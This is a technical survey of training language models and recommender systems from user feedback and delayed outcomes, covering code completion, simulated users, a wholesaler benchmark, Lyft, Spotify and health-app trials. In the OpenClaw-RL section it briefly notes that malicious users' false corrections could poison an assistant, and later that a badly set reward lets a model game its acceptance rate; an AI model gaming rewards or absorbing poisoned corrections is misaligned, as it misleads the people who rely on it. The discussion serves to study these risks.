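A programmer who dislikes a suggestion may correct it without writing a message. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on such corrections at the Chinese company Tencent. The model suggests code at the cursor. Echo records the text on either side and tracks what the programmer puts between, whether they accept the suggestion, edit it or ignore it. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, Echo treats the code between as the correct answer.

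A language model then cuts this code down to the length of one useful suggestion, and further checks remove broken code and passwords. Training is ordinary imitation rather than reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(c_t \mid \text{prefix}, \text{suffix}, c_{<t})$$

where c is the trimmed code. The model needs no theory of what a complaint meant, because the programmer has supplied the answer. Silence is informative too. If the programmer adds nothing, the example can teach the model to offer nothing, although Dong and colleagues kept only about one such example for every ten with code, since more of them made the model too reluctant to make suggestions.

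With 50,000 examples, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Among external users, it rose from 25.01% to 37.55%. These results come from real users of a working product, so they are more relevant to deployment than a benchmark score. But the internal figures compare successive months, during which the team kept improving its data processing, so they don't isolate the effect of learning from users. A model can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer doubtful suggestions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% internally.

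Echo uses the code that remains when the programmer moves on, usually after minutes or hours, as the correct answer. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this code may be a quick hack. They add that over days or weeks it becomes hard to determine which suggestion contributed to the final code. Much of the later rewriting described at the start of this report would therefore come too late to affect the training data.

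### Simulated users who always reply

Researchers can use language models to simulate users and test how fast a model would adapt if everyone gave clear feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to act as a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries and to react briefly to each summary that Qwen3-4B wrote. After 50 interactions, Qwen3-8B, acting as judge, preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time. After 200 interactions, the figure was more than 95%. When the simulated user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed what it had learned. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

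Fifty interactions is far fewer than the tens of thousands of ratings needed to detect a small improvement in satisfaction. But the simulated user had one simple, consistent preference and commented on nothing else, and the judge had instructions to ignore factual errors.

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can work with files on a user's computer. After each action, a judge model reads the user's reply or the tool's output and scores the action +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences, which replaces the raw follow-up in the teacher's prompt. Training combines the score with the distillation loss. The system also limits how far a hint can change any token's log-probability. With the limit used for personal assistants,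 the −3.00 for the comma in the earlier example would become −1.

Another model, Qwen3-32B, simulated all the users in the personal-assistant tests. It played a student who disliked answers that looked machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments, all working on school mathematics problems. A preference counted as learned once the assistant's first reply satisfied it in three consecutive sessions. The table gives the average number of sessions this took.

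| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints together | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

For a single user, changing the weights was no faster than storing notes. It had an advantage only when the three users shared a model. This may be because their preferences were related, as detailed grading and friendly comments both call for longer replies. Hints alone were the slowest method, partly because many replies contain no correction to learn from.

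The judge can mistake failures for successes, a problem these tests could not reveal. Its instructions count it as a success when the user moves on or a tool runs without an error. But a real user who moves on may have given up, and a command that runs without an error may delete the wrong file. Wang and colleagues also warn that false corrections from malicious users could poison the model, and that a model trained on one person's conversations may store private information.

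### Critics that know the answer

Written feedback is far more powerful when the critic is reliable and a program can check the result. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a large model, Qwen3-235B, criticise the answers of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama then tried again with the criticism in view. Unlike the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which only rescores the old answer, this one trains the model to give the second answer at the first attempt, and only to the extent that the second answer is better. With N attempts at a problem, the advantage of the revised answer y′ is

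$$A_i = R(x, y'_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_j)$$

where R is the task's reward and the y_j are the first answers. The choice of baseline is important. If criticism made every second answer correct, comparing second answers with each other would teach nothing. Comparing them with the first answers keeps the signal until the model no longer needs the criticism.

Before training, Llama solved 5.8% of logic puzzles about who is lying. It solved 37.3% after GRPO with a plain reward and 80.2% after training with criticism. A second method, which trains the model to predict the criticism, reached 88.0%. The differences were much smaller on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where Llama solved 52.6% with GRPO, 54.8% with revised answers and 56.7% with predicted criticism. Replacing the criticism with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect removed much of the benefit.

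Detailed feedback helps most when it refers to particular steps. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that self-distillation with a step-by-step critique beat GRPO by 16.11 percentage points. It also beat self-distillation with a reference solution by 5.27 points, because the critique changed only the tokens where the reasoning failed.

Feedback in deployment is seldom this good. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that raw failure messages often show that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure, and that self-distillation works poorly until the teacher has worked out the cause. Even then, the teacher's preferred action remains a guess. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies hindsight scoring to agents, using the observed result of each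 action as the follow-up, but never carries out the teacher's alternative during training. Testing the teacher's choices required restoring the environment to its earlier state and letting the teacher act, which is impossible with a customer.

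## Experiments on long tasks with delayed consequences

Because a simulator can restore an earlier state, researchers can run the same business twice from the same starting point, with a delayed penalty for bad decisions in only one run, and compare what an agent does. Such experiments can test two abilities that are easy to confuse. *Planning for delayed effects* means making good decisions now by considering their effects weeks later, which a model with frozen weights can do. *Learning from delayed feedback* means changing the weights once a late result is known. For example, a support agent might foresee that refusing a refund will lose a customer next month, even though its trainer has no way to train it on that outcome.

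### A simulated wholesaler

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, which simulates 90 days at a fruit and vegetable wholesaler. Each morning the agent queries the sales records, reads suppliers' offers and orders stock for walk-in shoppers and six restaurants and caterers. Its context resets every day, apart from a status report and its own notes. After the last day, a program calculates the profit.

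The agent can also arrange *cover*. If the warehouse then cannot fill a restaurant's order, the simulator buys the missing goods locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price. This often loses money on the day, and whether it pays off later depends on the version of the business:

- In a normal quarter, restaurants keep ordering as before, however often a delivery falls short.
- In a customer-loss quarter, they order less after a shortfall. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short cost the wholesaler two-thirds of their volume.
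- In a supplier-shock quarter, restaurants react in the same way, and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21.

Each of six businesses runs in all three versions, and the agent sees the same records on the first morning. The design varies whether there is a delayed penalty, but not how long it takes to arrive, so the experiment cannot show how performance changes as the delay grows.

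*How Much, Then Where* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about the effect of task length. It grouped attempts at tasks in a simulated household by their number of actions. An agent trained with credit spread evenly over each attempt succeeded in 94.2% of attempts with at most five actions and 82.6% of those with more than twenty. Assigning credit to individual actions instead raised the success rate by 0.4 percentage points in the shortest group and 5.6 in the longest. But longer tasks may also be harder, and a failing agent may keep going for longer, so these results do not show that delay alone caused the drop.

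Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models in 859 simulated quarters. For comparison, they wrote a fixed buying rule that bases orders on recent sales. The table gives average profits in dollars for some of the models.

| Buyer | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10,145 | 6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 9,346 | 6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12,545 | 4,640 |
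| Fixed buying rule | 10,051 | 4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,401 | −3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7,745 | −8,426 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5,711 | −9,939 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −117 | −12,942 |

Only the top three models beat the fixed rule overall, and all 16 did worse than a scripted expert, which averaged $10,795. Delayed penalties account for much of the difference between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about $2,300 behind the fixed rule in normal quarters and about $13,000 behind in the other quarters.

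### Diagnosis without action

The weaker buyers sometimes understood the problem but did not act in time. Bansal and colleagues examined nine models' notes and reasoning from 323 quarters in which shortfalls drove restaurants away. In 69 of them (21%), the agent wrote that its own short deliveries explained the falling orders. It also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings in only 12 quarters (4% of the total). Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never acted in time.

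The agents also often failed to act on their own forecasts. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote a sales forecast for a product, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. To measure the effect, the researchers replayed 50 episodes in which a model had noted that it should restock, this time placing the orders. The business ended the quarter better off by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

Some of the good performance came from good habits rather than from noticing the penalty. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had arranged full cover in customer-loss quarters, but also in normal quarters, where there was no penalty to notice. After day 14, none of the nine models reliably increased its cover more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones. One run showed that faster learning is possible. Gemini 4 Argon covered two restaurants on day 2, compared them on day 10 with the other four, whose orders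 had roughly halved, and then covered those as well. This was in effect a small controlled experiment, and the model learned from it without any change to its weights.

### Training on how the quarter ended

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train open models to do better. They first scored each morning's onion order separately. Training raised these scores but lowered the 90-day profit, because products share trucks, storage and cash. Next they trained a model to imitate 65,235 actions from the most profitable runs. It broke down in 17 of 24 tests, perhaps because the records left out the private reasoning behind the actions.

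Their final method restores a recorded quarter to a morning between days 60 and 85 and has Qwen3.8-27B finish it four times. All four attempts have the same past and face the same later chance events as the original run. An attempt earns a reward R of 1 if it ends with more profit than the original, and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\bar R}$$

where R̄ is the average reward of the four. If one attempt wins, its advantage is 3 and the others get −1, so a rare success has a large effect. If all four win or all four lose, the advantages are zero, which happened in half of the 16 groups.

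Using profit itself as the reward worked worse. A crashed attempt counted as a $65,000 loss, so when one attempt crashed, the other three got large positive advantages even if they had done badly. The share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the simpler reward, although the two methods also calculated advantages differently.

After four updates, the researchers tested the model on a business it had never seen. Its average loss was 4,495 dollars, compared with 5,984 before training. The difference of 1,489 dollars has a standard error of 1,133, so it could be due to chance. The change in behaviour was clearer. The model switched cover off 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and the number of quarters with losses above 10,000 dollars fell from three in twelve to one. It was about as likely as before to recognise that empty shelves hide demand, so training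 seems to have made it act more consistently on its existing knowledge.

The trained model's consistency had drawbacks. It kept too little stock and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. In five of the twelve quarters, it ran short of the cash needed for cover.

Improved instructions may have helped more than the new weights. On another business, which the researchers used for development, the instructions turned an average loss of $8,599 into a profit of $1,216, partly by preventing crashes. Training then added $1,203, well within the margin of error. This gives some support to the view that stored text can replace weight updates, but people, not the agent, extracted the rules in those instructions from the records.

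### Trying again after a failure

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, let a model correct itself during training. The model attempts a task and receives feedback. If it falls short, it writes a reflection on how to improve, then attempts the same task again with the reflection in its context. Reinforcement learning adjusts both attempts and the reflection, which earns the reward of the second attempt. Finally, the model learns to imitate its successful second attempts without seeing the reflection:

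$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(r^{(2)} > 0)\,\log \pi_\theta(y^{(2)} \mid x)\right]$$

Here x is the task, y⁽²⁾ is the second attempt and r⁽²⁾ is its reward. 𝟙 equals 1 if the reward is positive and 0 otherwise, so failed retries are ignored. The last step lets the deployed model act well on the first attempt.

The paper's headline gains of 81% and 11% are percentage points, measured against GRPO with roughly equal computing power. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target, and in FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. The models had to work out the rules of both games and were rewarded only for winning. HotpotQA questions require several searches of Wikipedia. The table shows average rewards multiplied by 100.

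| Task and model | GRPO | Retry without a written reflection | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 6 | 59 | 87 |
| Sokoban, Olmo3-7B | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 86 | 60 | 94 |
| FrozenLake, Olmo3-7B | 39 | 54 | 66 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 45 | 48 | 56 |
| HotpotQA, Olmo3-7B | 47 | 46 | 50 |

The gain of 81 points comes from one model on one game. About 53 of those points remained when the model saw its first attempt and tried again without reflecting, so the retry contributed more than the reflection. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), retries also helped an agent with no memory of its earlier attempts, raising the share of questions it solved from 36% to 50%. On FrozenLake, though, Qwen3-4B did worse than with GRPO unless it wrote reflections. Both games last at most eight moves, so they test sparse rewards much more than long delays.

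*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) combines retries with finer credit assignment on longer tasks. The model grades itself on several skills and identifies the turn that decided each grade. The grades only divide up the reward from the environment, so the model cannot increase its reward by grading itself generously. The method scored 11.5 points higher than GRPO in ScienceWorld, where an agent performs simulated experiments over up to 30 turns. It showed no clear gain on HotpotQA, where the skills varied less independently.

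*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't need a second attempt at the same task, which a customer seldom gives a support agent. After each attempt at a programming task, the model explains what went right or wrong, and is then trained to predict the words of the explanation, but not the actions. After 20 updates, the share of tasks Qwen3.5-4B solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates. On two tasks that the original model had failed 64 times out of 64, the trained models succeeded only 1.75% and 3.29% of the time.

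The method doesn't check whether an explanation is true. A programming agent can at least use error messages and test results, but a support agent would have to guess why a customer stopped ordering.

### Rewriting a failure as a success at something else

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO (unrelated to Tencent's Echo), a method that turns failures into useful notes without changing any weights. After an attempt, the model lists goals it now knows how to reach, writes a short plan for each and stores the plans. If a plan for the same goal already exists, ECHO keeps the shorter one. In one example, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but had seen a grey star, so it stored directions to the star.

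The researchers tested GPT-4o in simulated four-room buildings, where the objects returned to the same places before each request. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than a standard agent's and 42% higher than the next best method's. Of the 40 rewritten plans that the agent followed, 34 worked. In a simulated office, where the agent had to get information from colleagues, ECHO needed about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the standard agent but was slightly less accurate than the best alternative.

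A support agent could use this method on an unresolved complaint to learn how to reach a courier, if the procedure stays the same, but it could not learn how to keep customers, because the conversation doesn't show whether a rewritten reply would have made them stay.

### A hint at the step that went wrong

Another way to learn from a long attempt is to correct a single step. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error message and continues with hundreds of valid calls. The mistake has almost no effect on the final reward. During sandbox training, Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at that turn, such as a reminder of the available tools. It then applies the self-distillation described in the previous section to that turn only, using the hint in place of a user's follow-up. This makes the model less likely to call the wrong tool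 and more likely to call a valid one. Cursor still trains on the whole attempt with ordinary reinforcement learning at the same time.

Cursor used hints for coding style and communication as well as tool calls, but published no comparison of results with and without them. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so its better performance is weak evidence that the hints helped.

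*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the content of a hint matters a great deal. When the teacher was shown a complete successful attempt at every turn, the agent performed worse than with no training. The teacher rewarded copied actions even where they did not fit the agent's situation. Using short comments on individual turns, written after the attempt was over, matched GRPO with one-eighth as many attempts.

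A missing tool is an easy case because the error appears immediately. In the delivery-date example, a hint at step 18 could show the coding agent how the site stores dates, but the maintainer's rejection does not show that the mistake happened at step 18. *HINT-SD* (2026) has a model review the finished attempt to find such steps, and the quality of its corrections is limited by how accurately the model finds them.

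### Delay on the simulator's clock

The wholesaler experiment simulates a 90-day quarter, but the trainer gets the result of every attempt as soon as the program finishes, while the model that produced it is still current. The experiment therefore tests credit assignment over a long task without the censored outcomes and outdated data that real waiting causes. Researchers could add these problems, and measure how much late results impair learning, by withholding each result until the model had gone through several more updates.

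The simulator also makes the delayed damage easier to count. At the end of the quarter, it subtracts an estimate of the sales the wholesaler will lose over the next 28 days because restaurants were disappointed. It can estimate these losses because its designers wrote the rule for how restaurants react. A real wholesaler would have to predict them from early signals, with all the risks of a surrogate index.

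Real restaurants also differ from one another. One may forgive a missed delivery after a phone call, another may leave because a competitor is cheaper, and neither has to say why. Bansal and colleagues can return a simulated restaurant to the morning before the missed delivery and try four different orders. A real wholesaler gets one attempt, and if the restaurant leaves, the wholesaler may never learn whether the missed delivery was the reason.

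## Ride matching, recommendation and health apps that learn from outcomes

A few companies and research teams have trained systems on delayed outcomes they could not replay. Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, uses such a system to match drivers with riders, and Spotify uses one to recommend podcasts. Researchers have also tested health apps that change their messages during a clinical trial. All of these systems choose from a list of options instead of writing text, which is a large part of why they can learn from so little feedback.

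### What a driver's position is worth

Every few seconds, Lyft's software matches the waiting riders in an area with free drivers. The nearest driver may not be the best choice, because a ride also moves the driver. A driver who takes a passenger to a busy airport will soon find another fare, while one who ends up in a quiet suburb may wait a long time. Each match therefore affects people who have not yet asked for a ride.

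Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain how Lyft puts a number on this effect. A value function V estimates how much an average driver at a given place and time will go on to earn. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 before logging off and another earns $150, being in Oakland at 7 a.m. is worth $225. The advantage of a ride is then

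$$\Delta = r + (1-p)\left(\gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

where r is the expected fare, p the chance of a cancellation, d the length of the ride and γ the discount factor. The driver is now at s and will finish at s′. Suppose that s is worth $100. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, a $20 ride to an airport worth $120 has an advantage of $40. A $25 ride to a suburb worth $70 has an advantage of −$5, although the fare is higher. The software picks the set of matches with the largest total advantage.

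Lyft updates V, its estimate of a location's value, after every match by temporal-difference learning, using the fare and the current estimate for the destination. The software can therefore learn from a match immediately instead of waiting for the driver to finish work. When a driver waits without a fare, the estimate for that location falls slightly. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed above the previous week's and then came back down within days.

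Ride-hailing suits this method unusually well. Thousands of drivers pass through the same places at the same hours, and all of them share one value function. The rider has already entered the destination, so the software only has to estimate the value of having a driver there. Lyft kept the function simple, building it from factors such as map squares, times of day and vehicle types. Azagirre and colleagues considered a neural network too opaque for such an important part of the business.

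### Switching the algorithm on and off

An ordinary A/B test would have understated the effect of Lyft's new algorithm. If the algorithm had matched only half the riders in a city, it would have moved drivers to better places, and the other half would have found those drivers there too.

Lyft instead ran *switchback experiments*, which turn an algorithm on and off for everyone in a city. In a simplified version with one-hour periods, one algorithm is chosen at random for the first hour of each pair, and the other runs in the second. The following week reverses the order, so that both algorithms run at 8 a.m. on a Monday, for example. Analysts discard the data around each switch. Because the new algorithm can only move drivers by giving them rides, most measures took two to three hours to settle. Lyft therefore needed periods of more than four hours, which gave fewer comparisons per week and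 made the test longer.

During a month of switching, the new algorithm reduced the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver by 13%. Riders cancelled 3% less often, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft introduced the algorithm in all its regions in 2021 and estimated from internal models that it added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

Lyft's experiment does not show how much of the gain came from continual learning, although Behdin and colleagues cite Lyft as a success for that approach. The old algorithm ignored where drivers would end up, so a value function trained once on past rides and then frozen might have captured much of the gain. Azagirre and colleagues report no test of one. Because each test period lasted only a few hours, the experiment also cannot show whether better matching kept riders with Lyft months later.

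### Predicting sixty days of listening

Spotify has to wait much longer to find out whether a podcast recommendation was good, because it counts the days on which a listener plays the show during the 60 days after first trying it. A show released last week has no 60-day results yet, so a system that waits for them cannot tell which new shows people will return to. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to avoid this wait. A longer paper, also called *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), adds theory and live results.

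The method uses the fact that listening reveals itself day by day. Let Y be a list of 60 numbers for one listener, each 1 if they played the show that day and 0 if not. The model treats both the shows and their listeners as draws from normal distributions:

$$\theta \sim N(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad Y \sim N(\theta, V)$$

Here θ is the show's average activity on each of the 60 days, μ is the average across past shows, and V describes how listeners to the same show differ. (This V is unrelated to Lyft's value function.) Σ describes how shows differ, including how strongly activity on early days goes with activity later. If n people have tried a new show and Spotify has seen the same number of early days for each, the model's estimate for the remaining days is

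$$\hat\theta_{\text{late}} = \mu_{\text{late}} + \Sigma_{\text{late,early}}\left(\Sigma_{\text{early,early}} + \tfrac{1}{n}V_{\text{early,early}}\right)^{-1}\left(\bar Y_{\text{early}} - \mu_{\text{early}}\right)$$

As an invented example, suppose listeners to past shows were active on an average of 1.5 days in the first week and 1.5 days after that. Shows that averaged one more active day per listener in the first week averaged three more later. The standard deviation of first-week active days was 0.3 between show averages and 1 between listeners to the same show. A new show averages 2 active days in its first week. With 100 listeners, the model predicts about 2.9 later days, because the high average probably reflects the show rather than chance. With 10 listeners, it predicts only 2.2, because a few enthusiasts could have produced the same average by chance.

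Spotify updates these estimates as more days of listening come in, so early errors matter less than they would with a surrogate index, which replaces the final outcome altogether. Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on regret that halves with each bit of information early listening provides about a show's long-term appeal, beyond what finished 60-day records provide.

In simulations with real listening records from 200 shows, a system that used only whether people came back on the second day kept making poor choices. One that waited for full results did about as badly until day 60. The new method did nearly as well as a hypothetical system that saw all 60 days of results immediately. But it did little better than waiting when it began with an uninformative starting point instead of what it had learned from past shows, so a company with no record of finished outcomes could not expect the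 same benefit.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked shows by the chance that someone would try them, multiplied by the number of active days expected afterwards. To estimate those days, the old version used only listeners who had found a show at least 60 days earlier, and it gave new shows a default estimate.

| Change per recommendation shown | Recent releases | All shows |
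|---|---|---|
| People trying a show | Nearly +30% | Slightly down |
| Active days over the next 60 | More than +50% | +7% |

Across all shows, a company that measured only how many people tried a show would have judged the new version slightly worse. Spotify has since used the method to recommend podcasts to hundreds of millions of listeners.

Both versions put the highest-scoring shows first, so the test measured the value of early prediction, not exploration. It also counted only listening that began with a click on the recommendation, so it could not show whether people listened to more podcasts in total or dropped others to make room. Returning to a show is still only a proxy for satisfaction, although a better one than a first click.

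### Health apps that adapt during a trial

Researchers who test health apps have far fewer people to learn from, and they cannot wait years to see whether a reminder to walk prevented a heart attack. They usually base the reward on what happens over the next day instead.

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, report one of the largest trials, PEARL. Google enrolled 13,463 users of its Fitbit activity trackers and analysed 7,711 who met the criteria. Chance assigned each person to one of four groups. One group got no extra messages. The others got a daily message on one of six themes, in the morning or the afternoon, which makes twelve options. For one group the app chose at random, for another it followed the person's answers to an initial survey, and for the last it used reinforcement learning. The reward was

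$$r = \frac{y - y_0}{y_0}$$

where y is the number of steps in the 24 hours after the message and y₀ is the person's usual number on that kind of day. Someone who usually takes 5,000 steps and now takes 5,500 produces a reward of 0.1. The researchers retrained the model every week on the results of everyone in the learning group, and it sometimes chose at random to keep exploring.

After one month, people in the learning group took 296 more steps a day than those who got no messages and 218 more than those who got random ones. After two months, they still led the no-message group by 210 steps, but their lead over the random-message group was no longer statistically significant. The comparison with random messages matters most because it separates the benefit of learning from the benefit of being reminded. PEARL therefore gives good evidence that learning helped at first, but weak evidence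 that it kept helping. Choosing messages by survey answers did no better than choosing them at random.

A smaller trial found a much larger effect. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) sent text messages for 24 weeks to people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, and analysed data from 168 participants. For one group, an algorithm chose the messages using *Thompson sampling*, which draws a plausible effect for each option from its current estimates and picks the option with the highest draw, so uncertain options still get tried. Estimated daily steps rose by 19% in this group, compared with 1.6% in the group sent random messages and 3.9% in the group sent only a weekly question about mood.

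Better choices may not have caused the whole difference. The learning group averaged 2,277 steps on the first day, compared with 3,471 and 3,701 in the other groups, so some of its rise may have been a return to normal. The algorithm also left out the motivational message on only 9% of occasions, compared with 24% in the random group, so it may have learned mainly that sending a message works better than sending none. Phones also failed to record steps on an average of 20 days per participant.

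Missing responses are a more serious problem when the reward depends on a reply. In StayWell, a 60-day texting programme, the reward was people's answer when asked to rate their mood from 1 to 9. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,121 adults and found no significant difference in depression or anxiety between those who got messages chosen by the algorithm, messages chosen at random, or only the mood questions. Response rates were highest in the group that got only the questions. The algorithm built a separate model for each person from at most 60 ratings, and it had to compare six kinds of advice at three times of day with sending no advice. Depression scores fell by 25% across the three groups, so without the comparison groups the researchers could easily have credited the algorithm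 with the improvement.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) used data from electronic pill bottles as the reward, so patients did not have to reply to messages. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with learned messages than with no messages, but this comparison cannot show whether the gain came from the learning or just from being reminded. The trial also had only 60 patients.

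### Checking whether a small trial learned anything

A pattern that an algorithm seems to have discovered may be due to chance. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a way to check this in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. Their app, Oralytics, decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each of 79 dental patients a prompt about brushing. A sensor in the toothbrush measured how they brushed. The reward also included an estimate of how a prompt would affect later brushing, since prompts lose their effect when sent too often.

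After the trial, the researchers built a simulation from the data of the 72 patients with usable records. For each kind of situation, they removed any benefit of prompting from the simulation and ran the algorithm 500 times. If the algorithm still often seemed to find a benefit, the pattern in the real trial could have been luck. The check supported prompting in the evening when a patient had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. An apparent benefit in the morning, for poor brushers who had already received several prompts, was probably chance.

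Oralytics pooled everyone's data because each person provided only 140 decisions. In the simulation, pooling improved average brushing quality by only about 0.3 seconds over separate models, on an average of roughly 70 seconds. Simple engineering precautions may have been more useful. The app stored a schedule for the full 70 days, so patients still got prompts when the server failed, as it did at one point for 24 people.

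An app with little data can also reuse results from an earlier trial. The first version of HeartSteps, a walking app that Gazi and colleagues describe, sent suggestions at random. Researchers used the results to estimate how a suggestion affects later activity, then added that estimate to the immediate reward in the next version. Lyft does something similar with a driver's destination, but the HeartSteps estimate came from an earlier group of people and did not change during the later trial.

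### What carries over to language-model agents

| | Lyft | Spotify | Health apps | Support or coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Possible pairs of riders and drivers | Shows on a list | Two to about 80 | Almost any text or command, at every step |
| Volume | Hundreds of millions of matches a year | Hundreds of millions of listeners | Dozens to thousands of people | Often many tasks, few of them alike |
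| Delay | Seconds to hours | 60 days, with news every day | Usually a day for the reward, years for health | Minutes to months, or no outcome at all |
| Cost of a bad trial | A longer wait | An unwanted podcast | An annoying message, or a patient who stops reading | From a wasted minute to a wrong refund or broken software |

The measurement methods from these apps carry over best. For example, customers of a food-delivery company share a limited number of human support staff. If a new version of the automated support agent passes more complaints to those staff, customers served by the old version wait longer too, so an A/B test misestimates the new version's effect. Switching all customers between versions every few hours would avoid this problem when measuring waiting times, but it would not work for measuring whether customers leave weeks later, because by then both versions will have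 served them.

A company could also use Spotify's approach to compare versions of a coding agent. It would treat each version like a new show and use early corrections to estimate how much of that version's code will survive, with the same risks as a surrogate index. Predicting whether one particular change will survive is harder, because an agent writes each change only once, while half of the shows in Spotify's data had more than 5,800 listeners.

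Random exploration depends much more on having few options. If a quarter of the people analysed in PEARL were in the learning group, the app sent them roughly 115,000 messages, an average of nearly 10,000 for each of the twelve options. Behavioural experts had also written or checked every message, so a random choice could do little harm. A coding agent with only ten possible actions at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ possible trajectories, and most would be useless or destructive.

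Lyft's value function also relies on situations that recur, such as many drivers being in the same square of the map at 7 a.m. Lyft also knows where a ride will end, because the rider enters a destination. Conversations about a missing dinner are never quite the same, and the customer's future mood isn't known in advance. A language-model agent therefore needs a critic that can generalise from similar cases, with all the errors described earlier.

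A company can avoid part of this difficulty by giving the agent a short list of options for the most important decisions. The language model would still write the reply, but a separate algorithm would choose whether to offer a refund, a replacement or a phone call, and would record the probability of each choice. The company could then learn from outcomes which offer works for which kind of complaint, much as the health researchers do, but it wouldn't learn how to word the replies better.

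## Coding assistants trained on what developers keep

Code completion lets a language model learn from outcomes under conditions much like those at Lyft and Spotify. The model makes a small decision, gets feedback within seconds and soon makes a similar decision. Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Cursor announced a version trained on programmers' responses to suggestions. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

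### Teaching Tab when to stay silent

Unwanted suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes no model could know what a programmer will do next. One remedy is a separate filter that decides whether to show a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the filter GitHub Copilot had in 2022. The filter scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used a reward to teach the Tab model itself when to suggest nothing.

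In a simplified version of this reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion therefore earns more expected reward than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. A company that wanted a threshold of 40% would use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Without any penalty, even a suggestion with a 1% chance of being accepted would be worth showing, and the model would never learn to hold back suggestions. Rewarding the acceptance rate alone would cause the opposite problem, because a model could raise it by suggesting little except closing brackets.

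Tab can learn when to make a suggestion without calculating p. Suppose it shows a suggestion with probability q in a certain kind of situation. Its average reward is q(p − 0.25), which rises with q if p is above 25% and falls if p is below. If programmers accept only 10 of 100 such suggestions, the acceptances add 7.5 to the total reward and the rejections subtract 22.5, so the policy gradient makes silence more probable.

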